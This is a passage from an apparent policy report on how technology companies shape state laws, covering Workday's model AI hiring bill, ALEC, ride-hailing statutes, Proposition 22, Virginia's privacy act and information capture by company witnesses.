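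The data also cover a single year, and states with well-resourced legislatures may have adopted their ALEC bills earlier. Hertel-Fernandez answers that ALEC writes new models every year and that many of the same states led its lists in other years. He checked the scorecard against legislation in the ten states and could match nearly all of it. He calls the results correlations because he had no case in which a legislature's resources changed for unrelated reasons.

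LSE's *How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues* reports a partly opposite result from Mary Kroeger, who used a different method to detect copying and found that legislators with more experience and resources were more likely to introduce ALEC bills. The two findings may be compatible, because Hertel-Fernandez measured reliance on ALEC, the share of each legislator's bills that came from the group. For example, a senior member who introduces 60 bills, four of them from ALEC, uses more ALEC bills than a newcomer who introduces ten and takes two from ALEC, but relies on ALEC less.

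### Copying from other states

Legislators also copy laws that other states have already passed, so a company that gets its wording into one statute may not have to lobby for it in the next state. Hansen, Jansa and Gray (2018), in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, used cosine similarity to follow 12 policies across the 50 states between 1982 and 2014. Less professional legislatures copied more text from states that had acted before them, most likely because they lacked money for staff. The study measured copying from any earlier state, whether or not a company wrote the original, so it supports Hertel-Fernandez's point about staff better than his point about business.

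Similar laws in different states sometimes originate with an interest group. On two issues in an LSE (2015) article, state legislators tended to work from interest groups' models rather than other states' experiments. In the study of 12 policies, state laws were more alike when a model bill was available. A researcher who compares only the laws of two states might therefore conclude that one learned from the other when both copied the same interest group's model.

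Copied laws may also work less well. Jansa compared how much text states had copied in their laws on vaping, bullying and organ donation with public health surveys and donor registrations. He told Route Fifty (2022) that copying was associated with "about a 12% reduction in success", but that having the policy at all achieves most of the benefit. A legislature that copies may miss local problems that the original drafters never had to consider. The legislatures that copy most may also have the least money to carry out a law, in which case copying would explain less of the reduction.

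### How much copying is there in AI bills?

Pham and colleagues searched 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions, introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, for the language of three model bills. These were Workday's, ALEC's Model State Artificial Intelligence Act, and the Online Civil Rights Act, written by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, an advocacy group. The researchers counted a bill as highly similar if at least ten sentences of a model, each at least ten words long, scored 80 per cent or more for similarity against the bill's text.

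| Model bill | When it appeared | Similar bills, 2023 | 2024 | Early 2025 | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | December 2023 | 4 | 3 | 5 | Congress, Illinois, New York, Massachusetts, Washington |
| Workday | Public in March 2024 | 3 | 5 | 1 | Illinois, California, New York, Washington, Oklahoma, Rhode Island |
| ALEC | August 2024 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Indiana, North Carolina, Texas, Utah |

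That makes 25 matches, or about 1.4 per cent of the bills. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation* (2026), a conference paper on more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025, also found little copying between states, most of it in definitions. Repetition within a state was common, as one would expect when legislators reintroduce a failed bill the following year.

The two studies have different limitations. Pham and colleagues could find only copies of the three models they already had, so they would have missed a company draft that never leaked. They analyzed the latest version of each bill, which may have lost wording that was in the first, and for bills of more than 5,000 words they kept only the opening and the passages around AI-related keywords. Their ten-sentence threshold would also miss a bill that took only a single definition from a company, and the conference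 paper found that states were copying definitions.

A copied definition can matter more than ten copied sentences elsewhere, because it settles which companies and products the law covers. In Workday's draft, the most disputed words were in the definition of an automated decision tool. A low average across all AI bills can also obscure copying in the bills that a company has most reason to influence. Roughly 30 per cent of the bills that Pham and colleagues studied would set up task forces, which a seller of hiring software has little reason to draft. Only 319 were in the group that would impose duties such as assessments and notices on AI developers and users. If all nine Workday matches are in that group, they make up almost 3 per cent of it, a large share for one company.

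Both studies support the conclusion that most AI bills are not copies of a company's text, but they can't rule out that company wording matters in the bills that would regulate companies most.

### Workday's bill on automated decisions

More than half of the Fortune 500 use Workday, whose products include AI software that helps employers decide whom to hire. In October 2023 Chandler Morse, a Workday vice president, told Maryland legislators that he was having active discussions in at least five state capitals. He urged them to settle on a common model so that regulation would not "collapse under its own weight". Recorded Future News later obtained the company's draft, which Workday had marked confidential, and described it in The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* in March 2024.

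The draft relied on impact assessments, in which a company examines and documents the risks of its own tool. Workday (2023) had already recommended them in a policy paper as a proven method that many firms knew from privacy law. AB 2930, a California bill that closely resembled the draft, would have required both the developer of a tool and the "deployer" that used it, such as an employer, to assess it every year for possible harm to people of different races, sexes, ages and so on. Both would also have had to run a program to manage the risk of discrimination. The deployer would have had to notify people before using the tool to make decisions about them, and could not have used a tool that discriminated.

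In slides for a task force of state legislators, Workday argued that developers and deployers should have different duties. It reasoned that developers know how a tool was built but do not make the final decisions, so they should inform deployers, who should inform the public. This division is sensible, and it also suits Workday, which builds such tools and sells them to employers.

The duties applied only to an "automated decision tool", which was defined narrowly. The term covered only tools developed and marketed, or modified, specifically for consequential decisions. That might leave out an employer who sorts job applications with a general-purpose chatbot. The tool also had to make the decision itself or be the "controlling factor" in it.

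If software ranks 400 applicants and a recruiter interviews only the top 20, the employer rejects the other 380 on the ranking alone, but it could say that a human made the decision. If the employer is right, it need not assess the software or even tell the applicants about it. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, called this "a loophole that swallows the entire law". Workday's draft required no independent audit and gave workers no right to sue.

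"Controlling factor" could have a broader meaning. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered an earlier bill, AB 331, in April 2023. Its staff interpreted the term as a factor that ultimately determines the decision, so that a significantly different output would have led to a different result. The ranking software would probably meet that test. But AB 331 didn't define the term, and an applicant who never learned about the software couldn't argue that it met the test.

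Workday told The Record that a law should distinguish decisions that AI controls from those in which an informed human uses its output and remains accountable. It defended impact assessments as a "tried and tested tool" and pointed out that California's attorney general and Civil Rights Department would oversee compliance. The distinction is fair in principle, since few people would want a full assessment of a tool that only sorts applications by date. The enforcement argument is weaker, because committee staff in California had heard that the Civil Rights Department lacked the staff and resources to hold enforcement hearings.

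### How the wording reached six states

The Record matched central parts of the draft to six bills from early 2024. *California to consider regulating AI algorithm bias again* (He, 2024) lists them as AB 2930 in California, HB 5116 in Illinois, H 7521 in Rhode Island, SB 2 in Connecticut, S 5641 in New York and HB 1951 in Washington. Pham and colleagues later confirmed five of the six, but Connecticut's bill fell below their threshold, possibly because legislators had been revising it. The software also found Oklahoma's HB 3835, which the reporters had missed.

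James Maroney, the Connecticut state senator behind SB 2, said Workday executives had sent him their model bill and he had considered its ideas. He also ran a working group of legislators from several states who wanted consistent AI laws, and a Workday executive presented the company's approach to the group on 1 March 2024. Clyde Shavers, who wrote the Washington bill, said he had worked with Workday and other technology companies. He had also talked to a California legislator whose bill Workday had helped to shape.

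These contacts explain how a company's wording can reach states where it hasn't lobbied. Workday said it did no lobbying on AI in Illinois or Rhode Island, yet both states had matching bills. Legislators share drafts with each other, and a bill from California or Connecticut looks like a colleague's work. Shavers had a good reason to want consistent laws, since conflicting rules are hard for companies to follow, but legislators who agree on one text also accept its loopholes.

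Estimates of how far the wording spread depend on how strictly one counts. In *Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace* (2026), the Communications Workers of America, a labor union, warns its members about the "Workday Bills" and lists 11 states where legislators had introduced them. The figure comes from an October 2024 presentation by the Center for Democracy and Technology, which was campaigning against the bills. Using their threshold, Pham and colleagues found such bills in only six states. The longer list may include bills that kept the structure but reworded the sentences, which the software could miss, or bills that only addressed the same problem.

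The wording may not have begun with Workday. AB 331 already used "controlling factor" in April 2023, almost a year before the company's draft became public. Workday was not on the list of registered supporters that month, though He reports that it backed the bill that year. The company may have helped write AB 331, or it may have turned California's wording into a model for other states. Pham and colleagues say they cannot tell which came first. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC* (2024), treats AB 331 as the common ancestor of the later California bill, the Connecticut bill and a Colorado law.

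Workday was also not responsible for every weakness in AB 2930. The bill dropped AB 331's provision letting individuals sue deployers, which he describes as one of several changes requested in a letter from dozens of opposing business groups. Those groups may therefore have removed more protection from the bill than Workday did. When Microsoft joined Workday in backing AB 2930, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who introduced both bills, said the support took "some of the wind out of the sails of opposition".

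### What became of the bills

By early April 2024 none of the six bills had cleared a committee. AB 2930 cleared one later that month, after Bauer-Kahan agreed to change it. Unions and privacy groups worried that an employer could escape the law by having a human rubber-stamp the software's recommendation, so she replaced "controlling factor" with "substantial factor". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2930* (2024) explains that she wanted to cover tools that influenced a decision without settling it, but not those too minor to alter the outcome. She also added a power for the Civil Rights Department to sue and a ban on developers supplying discriminatory tools.

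Workday still supported AB 2930 at the April hearing but later changed its position from "endorse" to "support if amended". In Pluribus News' *Top tech firm pulls support for Calif. AI bill*, Morse blamed earlier amendments and called the outcome disappointing. The episode shows that a legislature can start with a company's text and then rewrite it against the company's wishes, though it may lose the company's support by doing so. Bauer-Kahan lost an ally while most of the business lobby still opposed her.

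In August 2024 Bauer-Kahan narrowed the bill to employment decisions, but it still failed. Bloomberg Law's *AI Anti-Discrimination Job Bill Dropped by California Lawmakers* (2024) reports that it went to the inactive file about 15 minutes before the legislature adjourned on 31 August. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) records that State Senator Umberg requested the move. Bauer-Kahan tried again in 2025 with AB 1018, a broader bill that would have let people correct and appeal automated decisions. Bloomberg Law's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) reports that she held it back that September, partly because of objections from technology companies.

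Connecticut's bill failed in 2024 as well. The number of bills similar to Workday's draft fell from five that year to one in the first months of 2025. Pham and colleagues think press coverage and campaigning against the draft may have contributed to the drop.

Colorado, however, passed a related law in 2024, inspired in part by Bauer-Kahan's bills. As passed, it covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in a decision, the wider term that California had moved to. CWA cites the law as an example of good legislation, although it counts Colorado among the 11 states with Workday bills. So a law can be related to a company's draft without including the clause that critics most disliked.

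The Workday case is unproven under Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The company clearly promoted the narrow definition, and there is a good argument that it would have left many job applicants unprotected. But no one has shown that legislators would have written a broader definition without Workday, and the most prominent bill became broader on this point before it failed.

### Models from advocates

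The Lawyers' Committee has had at least as much success getting its language into bills. Its model was the basis for the AI Civil Rights Act, introduced in the US Senate in September 2024. In *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools*, Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026) found that the two texts matched almost sentence for sentence, except that the Senate bill left out a section on data security. They also report that 11 other bills, in Congress and several states, share substantial language with the model. The ACLU, which helped to produce the study, had endorsed the Senate bill, but the study used the same method for all three models.

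Here too, some of the matching bills may be older than the model bill. Four date from 2023, but the Lawyers' Committee didn't release its text until December of that year. It may have shared drafts earlier or borrowed from existing bills. ALEC finished its model AI bill in August 2024, so either of the two 2024 bills that match it could have come first.

Labor and consumer groups are also writing model bills. CWA's guide directs members to a set of model bills on workplace surveillance from a committee affiliated with the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation. It also says that Consumer Reports, the product-testing organization, is preparing a stronger version of Colorado's law for "friendly states". These groups want legislators to copy their text for the same reason Workday did, and an overworked legislative office may examine it no more closely than Workday's.

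Outsiders can check the Lawyers' Committee and ALEC models more easily, though, because both groups post their AI texts online, where an opponent or a reporter can compare them with a new bill. Only Workday and the offices it had approached could do that with the company's draft until Recorded Future News obtained a copy. By then, legislators had introduced all six bills.

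## What did technology companies get from the statutes they wrote before the AI laws?

Technology companies usually got laws that let them keep operating, plus control of the one or two provisions that mattered most to them, such as whether cities could add rules or whether customers could sue. The public often gained something too. None of the AI hiring bills that matched Workday's draft is known to have become law, so evidence of results has to come from earlier technologies, such as ride-hailing, consumer data, facial recognition and self-driving cars.

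The evidence that companies wrote the statutes is strongest for ride-hailing and good for Virginia's privacy act. In Washington State and Michigan, companies openly backed the laws and helped shape at least one of them, but no known document shows that a single company wrote either.

### Ride-hailing

In early 2014, Uber and Lyft launched without permission in Houston, Austin and many other cities. Over 100 local governments responded with bans or moratoriums, and late that year the companies turned to the states. Wen (2024), in *Informational lobbying, information asymmetry, and the adoption of the ride-hailing model policy*, writes that they joined ALEC and drafted a model bill in December. But Borkholder, Montgomery and colleagues (2018), in *Uber State Interference*, say that both companies renounced ALEC in 2014, although ALEC did circulate a ride-hailing bill that year. Insurance companies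 also helped shape the model bill.

Emails give firmer evidence for individual states. Borkholder and colleagues, writing for two labor advocacy groups, obtained the emails through public-records requests. In March 2015 a lobbyist sent the lead sponsor of Ohio's bill a draft, and in September 2016 an Uber manager sent two Oregon legislators what he called the final language. A Florida senator's staff emailed Uber the first version of a bill and called it "our Uber language". The researchers found no sign that Lyft had sent anyone a draft.

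The model bill dealt with a real problem, since most personal car insurance doesn't cover commercial driving. It required $1 million of liability coverage from the time a driver set off to collect a passenger until the end of the ride, but much less while a driver was logged in and waiting.

The companies gained more from two other kinds of clause, one overriding city rules and the other saying that drivers were not employees. Borkholder and colleagues cite an estimate that treating drivers as employees would add 30 per cent to operating costs. Cities have little power over employment status, which gave the companies another reason to prefer state law.

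Austin's city council required ride-hailing drivers to pass fingerprint background checks, and Uber and Lyft spent $8.6 million on a ballot campaign for a looser ordinance. Voters kept the council's rules in May 2016, and both companies stopped service in the city two days later. They came back a year later, after the Texas legislature passed HB 100, which preempted the rules in Austin and other cities and replaced them with statewide ones.

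| Requirement | Austin | Houston | Texas, HB 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company operating permit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| City permit for each driver | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vehicle standards beyond the state inspection | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limit on driver's hours in any 24 | 12 | 12 | None |
| Fingerprint background check | Yes | Yes | No |

HB 100 also dealt with employment status, but Borkholder and colleagues found no public hearing on that bill or Florida's 2017 bill where a legislator or company raised the subject. One Texas legislative aide was surprised to be asked about the clause.

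The laws spread quickly. By 2019, according to Wen, 49 states had passed 86 ride-hailing laws. Borkholder and colleagues counted 41 states that had taken away some or all local control. Texas A&M University researchers, as reported by Mobility Lab, counted 33 that did so explicitly and seven that did so in part. Oregon was the exception. Uber's authorship of the bill there is well documented, but the bill collapsed after news broke that Uber had used software called Greyball to keep city inspectors from hailing its cars.

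Wen compared the laws with the model bill and found an average similarity of 0.68 out of 1, though some of that comes from vocabulary any two ride-hailing laws would share. Wen's findings on when lobbying worked are more useful. The figures below show how much similarity rose when the companies went from an average number of lobbyists to a very high number (two standard deviations above average).

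| Condition in the state | Rise in similarity |
|---|---|
| No public hearing | 294% |
| Public hearing | 9% |
| Average press coverage | 172% |
| Heavy press coverage | 38% |
| Legislature with average resources | 152% |
| Legislature with high resources | 29% |
| Average number of taxi lobbyists | 227% |
| High number of taxi lobbyists | 195% |

Increases this large can't come only from the wording of enacted laws, since a law that scores 0.68 could rise by only 47 per cent before reaching the maximum of 1. Wen's data cover 250 combinations of state and year, most of them without a new law, so the results probably reflect both whether a state passed a law and how closely that law copied the model. Legislators may also hold hearings on bills they already distrust. Even so, the pattern fits earlier findings on ALEC, in which legislatures with fewer resources relied more on outside text. It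 also suggests that opposing lobbyists are a weaker check than a hearing.

Texas comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. Austin's voters had made their preference clear, the companies worked to overturn it, and the state did what the companies wanted. But the case lacks evidence that riders came to more harm without the local checks. The companies had a fair argument that differing city rules were costly to follow, though Borkholder and colleagues reply that a firm able to reprice rides every few minutes could have coped.

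### Proposition 22

In 2019 California's legislature passed AB 5, which let a company treat a worker as an independent contractor only if it met three conditions. One was that the work fell outside the company's usual business, which was hard for Uber to show for its drivers. Lyft, Uber, DoorDash, Instacart and Postmates responded by putting their own law on the ballot, according to KQED's *Proposition 22 Passes, Locking in Sub-Employee Status for Gig Workers*. Two academic critics quoted in Ballotpedia's *California App-Based Drivers Regulations Initiative (2020)* put the cost of the campaign at $205 million. In November 2020, 58.6 per cent of voters approved the law.

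Proposition 22 makes app-based drivers contractors as long as the company leaves them certain freedoms, such as choosing their own hours and refusing jobs. In return, the company must guarantee 120 per cent of the local minimum wage, pay some drivers a health care stipend and provide accident insurance. But the pay guarantee covers only "engaged" time, from accepting a job to completing it.

Suppose the minimum wage is $15 and a driver is engaged for six hours of a ten-hour shift. The guarantee is $18 for each of those six hours, or $108. That averages $10.80 an hour over the whole shift, which is below the minimum wage. The law adds a payment for each engaged mile, but nothing for miles driven between jobs.

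The drafters also made the law hard to change. The legislature can amend it only with the approval of seven-eighths of the members of each house. That is 70 votes in the 80-seat Assembly, so 11 members can block an amendment. An amendment must also further the law's purposes, and under the law's own terms, no change to the contractor clause does. Making drivers employees would therefore require another public vote, even if every legislator supported it. If a court strikes down the contractor clause, drivers also lose the pay guarantee and all the other benefits.

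Drivers and a union challenged the law, and in August 2021 a trial judge declared all of it invalid. In March 2023, the California Court of Appeal's *Castellanos v. State of California* (2023) restored most of it but struck out two definitions of an "amendment". One would have applied the seven-eighths rule to any statute that let an organization represent drivers in dealings with the companies, a subject the rest of the measure didn't regulate. In July 2024, the California Supreme Court's *Castellanos v. State of California* (2024) upheld the contractor clause but left open whether the amendment rule improperly limits the legislature's power over workers' compensation.

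In September 2025 the Assembly passed AB 1340, which gives ride-hailing drivers a way to unionize, by 56 votes to 14, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Uber, Lyft Driver Unionization Bill Sent to Governor* (2025). The appeal court's change mattered because that was 14 votes short of seven-eighths. LAist's *California gives Uber, Lyft drivers collective bargaining rights* reports that Uber and Lyft dropped their opposition in exchange for a second bill. That bill cut the coverage they must carry for crashes involving underinsured motorists from $1 million to $60,000 per person, which may leave people hurt in serious crashes with less compensation.

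Proposition 22 is also the best measured of the laws in these four cases. Jacobs, Reich and colleagues (2024) analyzed 52,370 trips by 1,088 drivers in January 2022 for *Gig Passenger and Delivery Driver Pay in Five Metro Areas*. They counted all working time, including waits, and subtracted the cost of driving.

| Median net pay per hour | Los Angeles and San Francisco | Boston, Chicago and Seattle |
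|---|---|---|
| Passenger drivers, without tips | $7.12 | $10.64 |
| Passenger drivers, with tips | $9.09 | $12.94 |
| Delivery workers, without tips | $5.93 | $0.48 |
| Delivery workers, with tips | $13.62 | $9.87 |

The guarantee probably helped delivery workers. Two thirds of DoorDash drivers in California received top-up payments under it, compared with 5 per cent of Uber's passenger drivers. But the comparison between cities can't isolate the law's effect, because pay differed for other reasons and Seattle had its own pay rules. The drivers also chose to upload their records to an earnings-tracking app, so they may not be typical.

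The companies have said that workers earn more than $30 an hour, but that figure depends heavily on which hours count. BRG (2025), in an analysis on the website of the coalition behind Proposition 22, counts only engaged hours and finds that just 7 per cent of drivers worked 20 or more of them a week. Engaged hours also affect eligibility for the health stipend, which requires at least 15 a week for one company. Instacart told reporters that about 11 per cent of its California workers had ever qualified and that 28 per cent of those had claimed the money, which means about 3 per cent of all its California workers claimed it.

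Drivers have also struggled to collect what the law promises. The Markup's *California Companies Wrote Their Own Gig Worker Law* (2024) reports that the state's labor department said it had no jurisdiction because it enforces employment law and these drivers are not employees. The attorney general's office said it prosecutes systematic violations but does not decide individual complaints. At least 32 of the 54 claims workers had filed related to Proposition 22 were unresolved. The mileage payment also missed its inflation adjustment two years in a row. The state treasurer's office, which was supposed to publish the new rates, did so only after two drivers noticed and complained. Drivers were potentially owed hundreds of millions of dollars.

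Whether the public benefited depends on what the law is compared with. Delivery workers seem better off than they would be with no pay floor. But California had already passed AB 5, and Jacobs and colleagues conclude that most drivers would earn more as employees. Their estimate doesn't show how many drivers the companies would have kept as employees.

### Virginia's privacy act

Dastin, Kirkham and Kalra's *How Amazon's lobbyists are killing U.S. consumer privacy protections* (Reuters) uses confidential Amazon documents to report that the company drafted the privacy bill Virginia passed in 2021. Amazon had increased its political donations in the state tenfold in the years before. Wyrich's *Lawmakers push for federal data privacy law* adds that Amazon persuaded a Democratic state legislator to introduce the bill.

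Amazon probably adapted the Virginia bill from an existing one rather than writing it from scratch. EFF, a digital rights group, traced it to a Washington State bill that large technology companies had backed for two years. Amazon and Microsoft both testified for the Virginia version.

Ordinary disclosure would not have revealed this. *HB2307*, a page on the bill by VPAP, a Virginia group that tracks political money, lists 17 organizations that reported lobbying on it. They include Amazon, Google, Microsoft, a gas utility and a carmaker. Virginia doesn't require lobbyists to name the bills they work on, and the list doesn't show who wrote what.

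The act gave Virginians new rights, such as asking a company for a copy of their data, having it deleted and opting out of its sale. Its most important clause lets only the state attorney general bring a case, so a person whose request a company ignores cannot sue under the act. Orrick's *Tale of Two Acts* (2020) names a private right to sue as a main reason that legislators in Washington State had reached an impasse over the bill there.

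Without a right to sue, people depend on a single office with limited staff, though such a right may also lead lawyers to bring weak cases in the hope of a settlement. Opting out also requires consumers to find each company and object. While the bill was pending, the Consumer Federation of America's *Virginia Legislature, Ignoring Consumer Groups, Steamrolls Bad Privacy Bill toward Enactment* (2021) called the bill "an illusion of privacy" and said companies could still discriminate against people who used their rights.

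Virginia's act then became a template for other states. *Laboratories of Capture* (2023), by Issue One, a group that campaigns against money in politics, examines seven states, including Connecticut, Utah and Montana. It describes lobbyists routinely giving legislators full bills and "technical" amendments that closely resembled the Virginia act. Issue One interprets this as a plan to establish a weak national standard. A legislator might just as reasonably copy Virginia's act because companies already know how to comply with it, and both explanations could be true of the same bill.

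The Amazon documents also describe a much larger effort to stop legislation. Dastin and colleagues report that the company killed or weakened privacy protections in more than three dozen bills across 25 states. Five members of Congress responded by calling for a federal privacy law, according to Reuters (2021). Virginia's act may therefore be influential partly because stronger bills never passed. The evidence on the act is mostly about lobbying and wording, and little of it shows whether companies now collect less data about Virginians.

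### Facial recognition in Washington State

Joe Nguyen, the state senator who sponsored Washington's 2020 law on facial recognition, worked for Microsoft, which sold the technology. Input's *A Microsoft employee penned Washington's sketchy facial recognition law* criticizes Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, for praising the law at length in a blog post before mentioning Nguyen's job. Biometric Update's *Facial biometrics specifically addressed in proposed Washington State data protection bill* reports that Microsoft had already testified in 2019 for a broader privacy bill that also covered facial recognition.

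None of this proves that Microsoft wrote the text. Nine other senators sponsored the bill, and Nguyen could have held the same views without the job. But the job was a conflict of interest, and this kind of influence differs from that of a lobbyist who supplies a draft, because Nguyen also had a vote.

Washington's law restricts how state and local agencies use facial recognition, but not how private businesses use it. According to the Washington State Senate's *Brief Summary of SB 6280* (2020), the first version already required agencies to tell the public before they used a system, test it in working conditions and have a person review significant decisions. The Washington Senate Democrats, the sponsor's caucus, say in *Governor signs facial recognition regulations into law* (2020) that the final law bars ongoing surveillance and requires police to have a warrant when they use the technology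 to gather evidence of serious crimes.

The most valuable clause for safety applies to the sellers. Biometric Update's *Washington state restricts facial recognition use with passage of Microsoft-backed law* reports that companies must let independent third parties test their systems for accuracy and bias. An agency that buys a system usually can't tell how often it misidentifies people, or whether it does so more often for women or people with darker skin. Outside testers can find out, and any fix the company makes can help customers in other states. Smith wrote that the law would "accelerate market forces" against bias. A company confident in its test scores would expect to win business from the tests, but the public benefits from them whether or not it does.

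Washington's facial recognition law gives people no private right to sue. The ACLU and the state's association of sheriffs and police chiefs both opposed it, for nearly opposite reasons. The bill passed the House 63 to 33, according to the Washington House of Representatives' *House Bill Report ESSB 6280* (2020). A few months later, the Security Industry Association's *Washington Facial Recognition Law FAQ* (2020) warned agencies and sellers that parts of the law were still ambiguous.

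Smith called the law an early and important model for others, but there is little evidence that other states copied it. There is also little evidence of its effects, partly because Governor Jay Inslee vetoed a task force that would have studied how accurate and effective the technology was and how agencies might abuse it. He struck out that section because the budget had no money for it, according to Inside Privacy's *Washington Enacts New Facial Recognition Law*. The testing duty is a real gain on paper, but no official body had the job of finding out how well it worked.

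### Self-driving cars in Michigan

Michigan's bills originally favored carmakers. Michigan Legislature's *MI SB0996*, introduced by 11 senators in May 2016, allowed only a "motor vehicle manufacturer" to take part in a "SAVE project", in which a company runs a network of self-driving taxis on public roads. In Stanford CIS's *Michigan moves forward with autonomous vehicle testing*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith explains that the original text allowed General Motors to run such a network but not Google or Uber.

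The committee held its August hearing at the offices of Nexteer Automotive, a car-parts company that supported the bills. General Motors and Ford also testified in favor, and nobody on the committee objected, according to Detroit Regional Chamber's *SAVE Act Paves Way for Autonomous Vehicle Testing in Michigan* (2016). State officials later said that seven companies had helped shape the final legislation. Fortune (2016) lists them as Fiat Chrysler, Ford, General Motors, Toyota, Google, Uber and Lyft. That account shows that companies helped draft the legislation, but not who proposed the manufacturer clause.

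Michigan Legislature's *2016 PA 0333* (2016) kept the clause stating that a person who is not a motor vehicle manufacturer "may not participate in a SAVE project". Uber told Fortune that it opposed the bill's "anti-tech protectionist elements", but that a companion bill, SB 995, resolved many of them. International Business Times' *Michigan passes new laws allowing driverless car trials on public roads* quotes Smith, who found the final wording confusing because it seemed to undercut the restrictions. The most likely explanation is that carmakers kept their clause and technology companies got a way around it.

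There was a safety argument for limiting the networks to manufacturers, who know how to build a car and have the money to recall one. But the act let them certify their own eligibility, and skill at making cars is little evidence that the software can drive. A legislature could have set one safety standard and let any company try to meet it.

In return for the privilege, the manufacturer took on unusually clear duties. It had to insure its fleet and fit each car with a data recorder and automatic crash notification. According to an analysis by the Michigan Senate Fiscal Agency, it also had to assume liability for every incident in which the automated system was driving and at fault. An injured pedestrian would not have to work out whether to blame the passenger, the software supplier or the carmaker.

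By February 2017, General Motors was also backing bills outside Michigan that could have kept Uber and Waymo, Google's former self-driving car project, from testing their vehicles (Yvkoff, 2017, *GM Backing Bills That Could Block Uber, Waymo from Testing Self-Driving Cars*). It is much less clear whether the Michigan clause ever kept a safe competitor off the road. If the companion bill gave rivals a workable way onto the road, as Uber's comment suggests, the harm to competition may have been small.

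### Clauses that recur

The companies' most valuable clauses often limited who could add to, change or enforce the law. Texas stopped cities from adding rules, Proposition 22 kept the legislature from changing drivers' status, and Virginia and Washington State gave individuals no right to sue. A company can accept a fairly demanding duty if it has some control over who enforces it. Proposition 22 is the clearest example, because it promised drivers a wage floor but removed them from the jurisdiction of the department that would normally enforce one.

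Companies gained much of the rest through definitions that sound technical. The definition of "engaged" time determined how much the California guarantee was really worth, and the definition of "motor vehicle manufacturer" determined who could run a robot taxi service in Michigan. Workday's "controlling factor" was a similar term.

The public benefited mostly where its interests matched a company's. Ride-hailing companies needed to settle the insurance question before they could operate openly, and Microsoft could expect to do well in accuracy tests. Even so, Washington's testing duty is stronger than many voluntary promises because outsiders can check the result rather than trust the seller.

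Competition suffered in different ways. Michigan's text favored established carmakers over newcomers. Uber and Lyft were newcomers when they used state law to escape rules that protected passengers and also suited taxi firms. Company-written law doesn't always protect incumbents at first, but once Uber and Lyft dominated ride-hailing, the laws written around their business protected their lead.

### Why four cases can't give a rate

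These cases are well known because they caused trouble, or at least suspicion. Reporters, unions and advocacy groups have little reason to request emails about a dull bill that a company drafted well. Suppose companies wrote 200 state technology laws, of which 20 harmed the public. If outsiders uncovered the company's role in ten of the harmful laws and ten of the other 180, half of the known laws would be harmful, compared with one in ten of all the laws companies wrote.

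Looking only at laws that passed adds another distortion. It overstates companies' success by omitting industry-backed bills that failed, such as Uber's Oregon draft and Washington State's 2020 privacy bill. It also understates their influence by omitting strong bills that companies stopped, like those in the Amazon documents. Nobody knows which error is larger.

Wen's study avoids part of this problem by covering all 50 states, including years when nothing passed. But it measures how closely legislators followed a model bill, and a state could copy the insurance section word for word and benefit from it.

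## What do lawmakers learn from company experts and witnesses, and how does it steer them?

A company can influence a law without drafting any of it, because lawmakers have to ask somebody what a technology can do, which tests are feasible and what a rule would cost. The developers of the most capable AI models know many of the answers best. Their evidence can stop a legislature from writing a rule that wouldn't work, but it can also mislead, since lawmakers seldom see what a company leaves out. Researchers have good data on who testifies to Congress and what kind of information witnesses bring, but nobody has yet measured how much company testimony has changed an AI law.

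### What developers know

A frontier developer usually works with a new model for some time before outsiders can use it. Its staff know how the model did in tests of dangerous abilities, including unpublished ones. They also know about incidents and near misses, and how much staff time and computing each safeguard requires. Legislators can learn some of this from academics, former employees and independent evaluators, but usually later and in less detail.

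*Law Proofing the Future* lists unequal information, rapid innovation, and concentrated resources among the conditions that make capture more likely, and AI has all three. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* adds that regulators find it hard not to defer to the expertise of the firms they regulate.

The simplest danger is selective disclosure. Suppose a developer runs 20 tests of whether its model would help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. The model refuses in 18 but gives real help in the other two, after the testers reword their questions. A company witness who describes only the 18 refusals would not be lying, but a senator could reasonably conclude that a law requiring such tests would be a waste of money.

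Cost estimates can mislead lawmakers in a similar way. A company might say that complying with a testing rule would cost it $2 million a year when it already spends $1.5 million on the same tests. The figure is accurate, but the rule would add only $500,000 to the company's annual spending.

Hall and Deardorff's point that lobbyists have strong reason to avoid being caught lying is much less reassuring about omissions, which are hard to detect. Outside researchers may be unable to fill the gaps. Birhane and colleagues cite work by Bak-Coleman and others on how AI companies skew research, for instance by publishing internal findings selectively and inhibiting independent studies. An academic who might contradict a company witness may therefore depend on evidence the company chose to release.

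### When there is too much information

A company can also gain influence by supplying more information than anyone else can handle. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes how this happens when federal agencies write rules. An agency must consider all the comments it receives, and the law does almost nothing to make commenters keep them short or clear. A well-funded group can send letters, memoranda and formal comments, then petition the agency to reconsider once the rule is out.

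Other participants need time to review each document. If a company files 600 pages of technical comments and a charity's only analyst can check 30 pages a day, the analyst needs 20 working days to check them all. Wagner points out that the company only has to wear its opponents down until they give up, not convince them. The agency then hears mostly from one side.

Wagner calls this information capture, and thinks it can happen even when officials are determined to resist it and nobody is trying to manipulate them. This makes it broader than capture as Carpenter and Moss define it, which requires the industry to intend the result.

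Wagner's main examples are pollution rules, and the argument only partly applies to legislatures. A committee has no duty to consider every document it receives, so an overworked aide can stop reading. But if an AI law leaves the details to an agency, companies can flood the agency with documents instead.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of information capture in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. They used software to extract the sources each comment cited. Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organization. In comments of the same length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

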